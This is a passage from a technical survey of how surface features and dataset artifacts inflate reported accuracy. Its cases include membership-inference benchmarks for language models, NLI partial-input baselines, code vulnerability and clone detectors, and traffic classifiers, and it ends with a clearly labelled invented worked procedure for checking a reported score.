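In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested this on eight published benchmarks. Their first rule for WikiMIA labels a snippet a member of the training data if the latest date in it is before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, this rule identified 52.3% of the members, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. A bag-of-words classifier trained on part of the benchmark identified 94.7%. The table gives their best result on each benchmark, in percent.

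| | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Recall at 5% false positives | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier ones against one month | Recall at 1% false positives | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Recall at 1% false positives | 2.5 | 2.7 |
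| LAION-MI (images with captions) | Recall at 1% false positives | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Recall at 1% false positives | 18.8 | 55.1 |

Three of these leads are too small to matter, but even a tie shows that a good score doesn't require any information from the model. Most of the blind classifiers were trained on labelled members and non-members of the same benchmark, while many attacks use no such labels. That would make a comparison of methods unfair, but it doesn't change this conclusion.

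Some of the benchmarks' makers had tried to prevent this. Both groups in the Gutenberg benchmark contain only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had put the members online earlier than the non-members and changed its file headers in between, for example by ending links in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even using only the text of the books, Das and colleagues identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. In the comparison of adjacent months, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a term from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

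Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations provide no evidence about whether models leak their training data. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but the attacks may do more than recognise dates, since an attack could also detect a real trace of training on a badly built benchmark. Checking this requires tests on randomly split data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran a range of attacks on the Pile, a public training collection with a random held-out part. On a lightly filtered version where the blind baseline was close to chance, neither the original attacks nor five newer ones did significantly better than random guessing.

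### Repairing the benchmarks

Even with a random split, a held-out text may also occur, in whole or in part, in the training data, because the web is full of copies. It is then unclear whether the text counts as a non-member. Removing such texts can again make members and non-members distinguishable by their words alone. Meeus and colleagues found that a bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 0.51 on the randomly split GitHub files in the Pile, but 0.86 after strict filtering of the non-members. Code contains so much repeated text that only unusual files pass the filter, while the members remain ordinary.

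*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) avoids the filter by using the order of training. Developers remove duplicates from the whole collection and shuffle it before training. If they also save the model partway through, the texts it has already processed are members and the remaining texts are non-members. The two groups then differ only by chance. On Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, four blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none significantly above chance.

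Those attacks use little compute, however, and one that uses more does find a signal. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on random halves of large collections. Their attack compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 other models, some trained with that text and some without, so a text with a low loss on every model no longer looks like training data. For models that processed their data once, AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on the model's size. For one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model trained twice on half as many texts.

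Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, match the two groups instead of splitting them at random. They use OLMo 2, whose developers published all of its training data:

1. Take candidate non-members from the same sources as the training data, and drop any text in which at least 20% of the 13-token sequences also occur in that data.
2. From the real training texts, choose equally many with nearly the same total length and word frequencies, and with similar dates where these are known.
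3. Where OLMo 2's developers had kept only texts above a quality threshold, take members from just above it and non-members from just below.
4. Train a bag-of-words classifier to tell the groups apart. Its AUROC is between 0.48 and 0.52 in every domain.

Two of the 18 attacks tied for the best average score, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest, compares a text's loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The better attacks averaged 0.86 on purpose-built mathematics problems but 0.59 on everything else.

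Shi and colleagues also built a version with members chosen at random from the training data, which brings back the differences in quality, date and wording. AUROC changed by up to 0.42, rising in some cases and falling in others. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the plain loss attack's AUROC by 0.29 and lowered the compression attack's by 0.31. A badly matched benchmark can therefore hide a real signal or create a false one.

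A statistical correction is another option. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) estimates how likely each example is to be a member based on its features, then weights the examples to make members and non-members comparable. In a test with deliberately mismatched images, this lowered an attack's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 it had on matched images. The method requires some members and non-members that look alike, so it could do little for WikiMIA, where the years separate the two groups almost perfectly.

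Many benchmarks have not been fixed. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked several recent ones for text and images and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. WikiMIA-24 updates WikiMIA only by moving the date boundary, so it probably has the same flaw. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges this but still uses WikiMIA-24.

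### When the baseline fails

It is tempting to treat a partial-input score near chance as proof that a dataset is clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that this is a mistake, because an artifact may be visible only in the combination of the two parts. Here is a dataset of four invented pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Follows? |
|---|---|---|
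| A dog is running. | A dog is moving. | yes |
| A dog is running. | A cat is moving. | no |
| A cat is running. | A cat is moving. | yes |
| A cat is running. | A dog is moving. | no |

Each premise and each hypothesis occurs once with each label, so a classifier that sees only one of the two sentences can't do better than 50%. But the rule "answer yes if both sentences name the same animal" gets all four pairs right without using the verbs. It would also wrongly answer yes to "A dog is running" and "A dog is asleep".

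Feng and colleagues found something similar in SNLI. BERT's accuracy was 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 88.3% with both sentences. Adding only the premise's last noun to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, which corrected a net 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one of the corrected pairs, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras. The matching names in BigCloneBench are another clue that appears when a classifier compares two inputs.

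Blind baselines have the same limit. An AUROC of 0.5 from a bag-of-words classifier shows only that the groups do not differ in a way this classifier could learn. *OLMo-Detect* removed texts with many familiar phrases from the non-members but did not apply this filter to the members. Matching word frequencies would not necessarily correct this. If the members contain more stock phrases, they would be easier for a model to predict even if it had never seen them, and some of the 0.68 could come from that.

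### When the baseline succeeds

A high partial-input score shows that a model could ignore the premise, not that it does, just as equal scores do not prove equal mechanisms. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by changing the premise and leaving the hypothesis alone. Suppose that 90% of the training hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, and compare two classifiers on these invented pairs:

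| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Reads only the hypothesis | Reads both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three friends are sharing a pizza. | Nobody is eating. | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| The restaurant is empty. | Nobody is eating. | entailment | contradiction | entailment |

Both classifiers are right about the first pair, and a test set full of such pairs would hardly separate them. The second pair does.

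Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premises of 300 SNLI pairs by hand so that the correct label changed. They chose pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had classified correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. A RoBERTa trained on both premise and hypothesis got 73% of the rewritten pairs right, so it used the premise. A bag-of-words model given both sentences got only 16%.

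The "they don't" in their title is still too strong. RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment, and its overall accuracy of 73% was well below the 91% it scored on the ordinary test set. Some of the new labels are debatable, which could explain part of the gap, but reliance on the old clues probably explains some of it too. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that models given the full input may still rely on one part of it, depending on the task and the dataset.

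Deleting the premise from a trained model's input is a poorer test than rewriting it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that without the premise, the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI fell to about 35%, which is what a model would score by always giving the most common label. The models may not have learned the artifacts, or a missing premise may simply make them give nearly every pair the same label. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits, which kept both sentences in place, did show that BERT relies on such patterns.

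In membership inference, the counterpart to rewriting the premise is to keep the text the same and change how often the model has seen it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies of 747 sentences from six novels in the training data of OLMo 2 and of Pythia. A sentence may be common in one collection and rare in the other. If exposure lowers loss, the model that saw a sentence more often should have the lower loss on it, compared with the other model. Among sentences from the same book, this effect was present but very weak. The rank correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters, so exposure explained less than 1% of the variation.

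The loss attack scored far higher on twelve famous lines, such as the openings of well-known novels, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. Its AUROC was 0.83 when the non-members were the same lines with a word changed, and 0.94 when they were newly written prose. The sample is tiny, but both tests used the same model and members, so the increase came entirely from the choice of non-members.

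## What the cases share and how to check a reported accuracy

In all nine cases, a classifier limited to surface features did clearly better than guessing, and in most it came close to or beat a far larger model. The table gives one result from each case, except the last, which has two rows because it covers two tasks. "What survived" means the larger model's performance once the feature could no longer help it.

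| Task | Surface feature | Source of the correlation | Simple baseline against model | Test that exposed it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions, BigVul | Word counts | Not established | F1 0.86 against 0.96 | Discarding word order | Not measured |
| Vulnerable functions, PrimeVul | 23 code metrics | Larger functions are more often vulnerable | F1 20.3% against 20.7% | Comparing versions of one function | Metrics explain at most 42% of the changes in predictions |
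| Vulnerable functions, PrimeVul | Length | Longer functions are more often vulnerable | AUROC 0.813 against 0.836 | Matching lengths, adding comments | AUROC 0.670 |
| Vulnerable version in a fix pair | Being the shorter version | Fixes usually add code | 87.5% against 81% (probes) | Fixes that removed code | 55%, near chance |
| Defective code changes | Lines added | Each line can contain a bug; labels favour large commits | AUROC 0.725 against 0.707 | A one-feature rule on more data | Not measured at equal size |
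| Code clones, BigCloneBench | Identifier names | A keyword search chose the methods | F1 0.93 against 0.96 | Renaming | F1 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Machine-written code | Length and layout | Training code is mostly Python contest solutions | F1 0.971 against 0.965 | New languages and sources | Macro-F1 0.24 to 0.49 for most detectors |
| Probe for correct code | Prompt length | Probably longer prompts for harder problems | AUROC 0.657 against 0.881 | Subtracting length | AUROC 0.842 |
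| Language inference, SNLI | Wording of the hypothesis | Crowd workers' habits | Accuracy 69.0% against 89.3% | Rewriting the premise | 73% |
| Training-data detection, WikiMIA | Dates and words | The two classes come from different years | Recall 94.7% against 43.2% | Randomly split data | Little or nothing for most attacks |

### Where the correlations came from

Many of these correlations arose because the examples in each class were obtained differently, as in BigCloneBench, SNLI and WikiMIA. Each method was a sensible way to get many examples with little effort.

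Labelling rules can add a correlation between label and size. A fix is more likely to change code from a long function or a large commit, so these are more likely to be labelled vulnerable or defective by accident.

A random split then hides these correlations and can also put closely related examples in both the training and test sets. Researchers who classify network traffic have measured how much this overlap can raise a score.

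### Network traffic and malware

Network operators want to know which application or malware produced a stream of encrypted packets. A classifier cannot read the contents, so it relies on visible features such as addresses, port numbers, packet sizes and timing. The packets exchanged in one connection form a flow. If packets from the same flow are in both the training and test sets, a classifier can recognise the connection instead of the application.

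Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test sets. Raising that share from none to all increased accuracy by about 33 points for a simple linear classifier and 32 for ET-BERT, a neural network pre-trained on traffic. When they masked addresses and ports, the gain was only about 8 points. They then compared a random split of flows with one that kept all flows started by the same machine in the same set. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for a dataset of VPN traffic (ISCXVPN) and one of malware and ordinary traffic (USTC-TFC). YaTC and NetMamba are pre-trained networks.

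| | ISCXVPN, random | ISCXVPN, separate machines | USTC-TFC, random | USTC-TFC, separate machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.2 | 18.9 | 97.8 | 74.1 |
| YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 | 98.7 | 75.4 |

On ISCXVPN, YaTC's lead over the linear classifier shrinks from 28 points to 4. Separating machines can leave less varied training data for each class, which might explain some of the overall drop in accuracy, but not why the more advanced models lose most of their advantage.

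Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, also report that pre-trained traffic models perform poorly when dataset shortcuts are absent. In *Lightweight Traffic Classification* (Pesek, Luxemburk and Hynek, 2025), a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training flow, judged by the first ten packets, matches or beats recent deep networks on eight popular datasets, even with a tenth of the training data. Pesek and colleagues attribute this to redundant samples.

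In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ranked packet fields by how much they reveal about the label in 19 public datasets. Addresses and ports ranked high for VPN, malware and application traffic. Yet setting them to zero lowered NetMamba's accuracy by only 1 to 10 points on the six datasets tested, perhaps partly because other fields still identify the connection. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a classifier given only the destination port lost 48 points on ISCXVPN when they kept each flow on one side of the train-test split, but removing that port from the full set of fields lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. A small loss after removing a feature is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses no shortcut.

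The evidence on malware is thinner. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) examined two neural networks that classify Windows programs from their raw bytes. Compilers leave unused "slack" bytes between the sections of a program. In harmless files, these bytes accounted for 26% of one network's relevance scores and 41% of the other's, compared with 9% and 11% in malware. The sample has only 420 files, and all the harmless ones come from the Windows 11 system folder, so they may share an unusual layout. Overwriting the slack bytes would be a more direct test, since the programs would still work.

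### How the cases differ

As with lines added, whether a surface feature is spurious depends on what the classifier is for. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the server name that a connection requests. The name is legitimate evidence of which application is running, but a poor basis for detecting malware because malware authors can change it.

In several cases, the feature's correlation with the label reverses from one set of data to another. Length does this between PrimeVul's ordinary functions and its fix pairs, and between machine-written Python and Java. These reversals make good tests because a classifier that relies on the feature scores below chance, while one that can't do the task scores near chance. A score near 50% is ambiguous, though, because real skill and reliance on the feature can cancel each other out.

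Training on reversed examples does not always remove a shortcut. Bian and colleagues tested SVulD, a detector trained to represent the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function differently, and found that it scored the vulnerable version higher in only 38% to 40% of PrimeVul's pairs. They point out that its training separates the two versions without specifying which should score higher.

The advantage of a larger model also varies once surface features are controlled for. RoBERTa did far better than a bag of words on SNLI's rewritten premises, and the clone detectors regained almost all their accuracy after retraining on renamed code. But most detectors of machine-written code, simple or complex, failed on new languages.

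Controls can change which model scores highest. On PrimeVul, the bag-of-words model has a higher overall AUROC than GraphCodeBERT, but GraphCodeBERT does better when the samples being compared are equal in length.

### A procedure and an invented example

The following benchmark and all its results are invented. It contains 2,000 submitted programs, 40 for each of 50 programming problems. A classifier receives a problem's text and a program, and must decide whether the program passes hidden tests. A neural network has a reported accuracy of 88%. The researchers used cross-validation, which tests every program once on a model trained without it, so each percentage point equals 20 programs.

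| Accuracy | Random split | Split by problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always "pass" | 70% | 70% |
| Program length only | 79% | 70% |
| Problem text only | 83% | 70% |
| Word counts of the program | 86% | 71% |
| Neural network | 88% | 74% |

**1. Computing the score of constant answers.** Always answering "pass" is right for 1,400 submissions. The network beats this by 18 points, so it has learned something that correlates with the labels, but this step can't show what. The comparison is worth repeating for every reported measure. For example, with "pass" as the positive class, the constant answer has an F1 of 0.82, which might look respectable on its own.

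**2. Train baselines on length, word counts and partial inputs.** Each baseline should get the same training data and as many tuning runs as the network, because an untuned baseline makes any model look better. The network scores 18 points higher than always giving the same answer. A baseline that uses only length gains 9 of those points, and one that uses word counts gains 16. A classifier that never sees the program gets 83% by learning which problems people usually fail.

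The 88% accuracy now supports only the claim that the network classifies 40 more submissions correctly than word counts do. This does not mean that the network counts words. Low baseline scores would not have shown that the benchmark was free of surface clues either, since some clues appear only when features are combined.

**3. Keep related examples on the same side of the train/test split.** Examples may share a project, an author, a source or a date. Here they share a problem, so all 40 submissions to a problem go on the same side. The network's accuracy falls to 74%, so 14 of its 18 points above the constant answer depended on having seen other submissions to the same problem. The researchers can still claim that, on unfamiliar problems, the network beats the constant answer by four points and word counts by three.

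Some of the 14-point drop may not come from a shortcut, because seeing correct solutions to a problem could also help a classifier judge new ones properly. A split also removes only the overlap it was designed to remove. If the same people submitted solutions to several problems, the network may still recognise a strong programmer's style. Yu and colleagues recommend reporting what the training and test sets share instead of leaving readers to infer it from the name of the split.

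**4. Match or balance on the suspected feature.** The researchers now compare passing and failing programs for the same problem that have nearly the same length. If the network scores the passing program higher in 60% of these pairs, it has some information besides the problem and the length, but not much. The researchers should also run the length rule on the same pairs, where it should get about 50%. If it does better, the lengths were not matched closely enough.

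Matching on length leaves other features in place, including ones that correlate with length. If the matched feature is real evidence for the label, matching also removes information that the classifier could legitimately use.

Adjusting the training data may help, but it doesn't replace this test. Bian and colleagues tried three training methods on PrimeVul that account for function length: weighting length groups differently, training a separate model for each group, and optimising for the worst-performing group. None raised CodeBERT's length-matched AUROC, and models trained with each method still ranked most fixed functions as more dangerous than the vulnerable versions.

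**5. Changing the feature alone, then the content alone.** The researchers take 200 failing programs that the network correctly rejects. They first add comments, which cannot make a program pass, and the network changes its answer to "pass" for 10 of them. They then repair the bug in each original program while keeping its length the same, and the network accepts 30. A perfect classifier would accept none of the commented programs and all 200 repaired ones. The network responds to the bugs to some extent, but it still rejects 170 working programs.

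This is the most direct evidence of what a trained model relies on, though the result depends on which edit is made, as it did with the four kinds of filler on PrimeVul.

An edit can also confuse a model simply because the input looks unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues tested this by setting the address fields in network traffic to zero, either only in the test data or in the training data too:

| Macro-F1 | Original | Test data edited | Both edited |
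|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |
| ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |

YaTC and NetMamba can reach their original scores on this split without the addresses, so their losses in the middle column do not measure how much information the addresses add. ET-BERT recovers only partly, which could mean that it depends on the addresses or that its pre-training does not suit the edited packets. Editing only the test data shows how the edit affects an existing model, while retraining shows how well a model can do without the feature.

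**6. Test on data collected differently.** Suppose that on another website 60% of submissions pass and the network's accuracy is 62%. The accuracy of a constant answer has to be recalculated for that website. Always predicting a pass would score 60%, so the network is only two points ahead. This comparison measures the network's performance there but does not explain why its accuracy dropped. The labels, the class proportions or the best alarm threshold may have changed, and an AUROC would show whether the threshold is the cause.

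Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one. The distribution of TCP window sizes, a field in each packet, changed greatly, while packet lengths hardly changed. A classifier that relied on window size could therefore fail after even a change of network.

**7. Report the difference from the best baseline, with a confidence interval.** On new problems, the network scores three points higher than word counts. To estimate the uncertainty in this lead, the researchers calculate the difference for each of the 50 problems. If these differences have a standard deviation of 11 points, the standard error is 11/√50, or about 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points, so the lead could be zero.

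Treating all 2,000 submissions as independent would give a narrower interval, but a misleading one, because submissions to the same problem resemble each other. If only the network is right on 180 submissions and only the word-count classifier is right on 120, that interval runs from 1.3 to 4.7 points.

Resampling is an alternative to the formula. The researchers draw 50 problems at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Bian and colleagues used 5,000 draws for their padding experiments, resampling fix pairs instead of problems. With either method, the interval accounts for chance in which problems are in the benchmark, but not for wrong labels or differences between training runs.

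### Finding features that nobody suspected

Most of this procedure requires a suspect, such as length. Several tools can suggest others.

**Input reduction** removes as much of an input as possible without changing the model's answer. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, adapted a method that programmers use to isolate bugs:

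1. Divide the program into two parts.
2. Ask the model about each part alone, and about the program without each part.
3. If any of these versions gets the original answer, keep it and continue from there.
4. If none does, divide the program into smaller parts and try again.
5. Stop when removing any single token would change the answer.

One of their models predicted a method's name from its code. It correctly predicted `onCreate` for a method that sets up a screen in an Android app. Reduction then removed almost everything except a call to another method named `onCreate`, and the model still predicted the right name with a probability of 79%.

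A programmer might well use this clue too, since a method that overrides an inherited one often calls the original, which has the same name. Input reduction finds a clue that is sufficient for the model's prediction, but a person must decide whether that clue is spurious. The remnant is broken code unlike anything in the training data, so the model may have used more of the original program than the remnant contains.

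Across four models and two tasks, Rabin and colleagues could remove an average of 61% to 94% of the tokens the method was allowed to remove. Inputs with wrong answers shrank about as much as those with right ones (64.8% against 62.9%), so how far an input shrinks is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

**Saliency methods** score each token by its influence on the answer. Many use the gradient, which measures how much the model's output *f* would change if *xᵢ*, the list of numbers representing token *i*, changed slightly. The score can be the gradient's length, ‖∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*‖, or its product with the input, (∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*)·*xᵢ*. Integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of inputs between a neutral one and the real one. LIME hides random tokens many times and fits a linear model to the resulting answers.

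These methods often disagree. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a film review in which one method rates the word "eastwood" as the most important and two others rate it the least. To find out which methods to trust, they planted shortcuts in three datasets. The simplest shortcut was a made-up token that determined the label. In the others, two tokens determined it together or by their order. Models trained on these data scored nearly 100% on examples labelled by the shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the planted tokens must have determined the first models' predictions. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, from its worst dataset to its best. An LSTM is an older type of neural network for text.

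| | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.37 to 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 to 1.00 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown or masked token as neutral input | 0.71 to 1.00 | 0.47 to 0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 trials | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 1.00 |

Using the length of the gradient to find the planted tokens worked very well on BERT, but it found only about half of them on most of the LSTM datasets. Each result comes from a single training run. None of the planted shortcuts involved text length or layout, so a good score here does not mean that a method would find shortcuts of that kind.

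Results also depend on the method's settings. With padding as the neutral input, integrated gradients found as few as 10% of the planted tokens in BERT. Perasso and colleagues also used padding for their malware figures of 26% and 41%. Their networks are of a different type, so the BERT result doesn't refute those figures, but it is a reason to treat them as rough.

**Feature-preserving and feature-removing edits** test whether a detector responds to the flaw itself. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, wrote rules that recognise ten kinds of flaw and edit them automatically. Suppose a program copies 40 bytes into a buffer with room for 10. Shrinking the buffer to 9 bytes preserves the flaw, so the detector's answer should stay the same. Enlarging it to 40 removes the flaw, so the answer should change.

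They tested five detectors on SARD, a collection of mostly artificial programs with labeled flaws. On average, the detectors changed their answer after about 2% of the preserving edits and kept it after about 84% of the removing edits. A detector that ignored every edit would score 0% and 100%, not far from these results, so the low 2% figure is not evidence of understanding.

The same framework makes edits that should not affect a classifier's predictions. Renaming identifiers cut LineVul's precision by more than 67%, while changing the indentation changed it by at most 1%. On BigVul, however, removing the spaces at the start and end of lines cut LineVul's F1 by more than half. A network can evidently depend on spacing in one dataset but not in another, so each benchmark needs its own check.

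**UNMASK** looks for candidate features as well as testing them. The rules of Das and colleagues cover only features that a person has listed, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model propose them:

1. The language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each as a short test that a program can run, such as whether the second sentence contains "never".
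2. The program runs every test on the training data and keeps the patterns that go with a label, first in one part of the data and then in another.
3. It looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different label. If the classifier wrongly chooses the associated label there more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern stays on the list.
4. A language model edits the pattern out. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, a second language model checks that the correct label has not changed, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

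The last two steps matter because a strong correlation doesn't reliably show which features a model uses. In MNLI, the odds of contradiction are ten times as high when the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no" as they are for other pairs. Yet the test did not show that either BERT or RoBERTa relied on this pattern.

Language models can also propose patterns that a search for single words would miss. On a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, the ten words most closely associated with the labels were all insults, but six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained terms for demographic groups, which are a more worrying basis for calling a comment toxic. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced for nine of these patterns, its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 59% to 72%.

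UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into such a test, which excludes many differences in topic or style. An edit may also change more than its target. In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label, but edits often remove patterns that occur together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.
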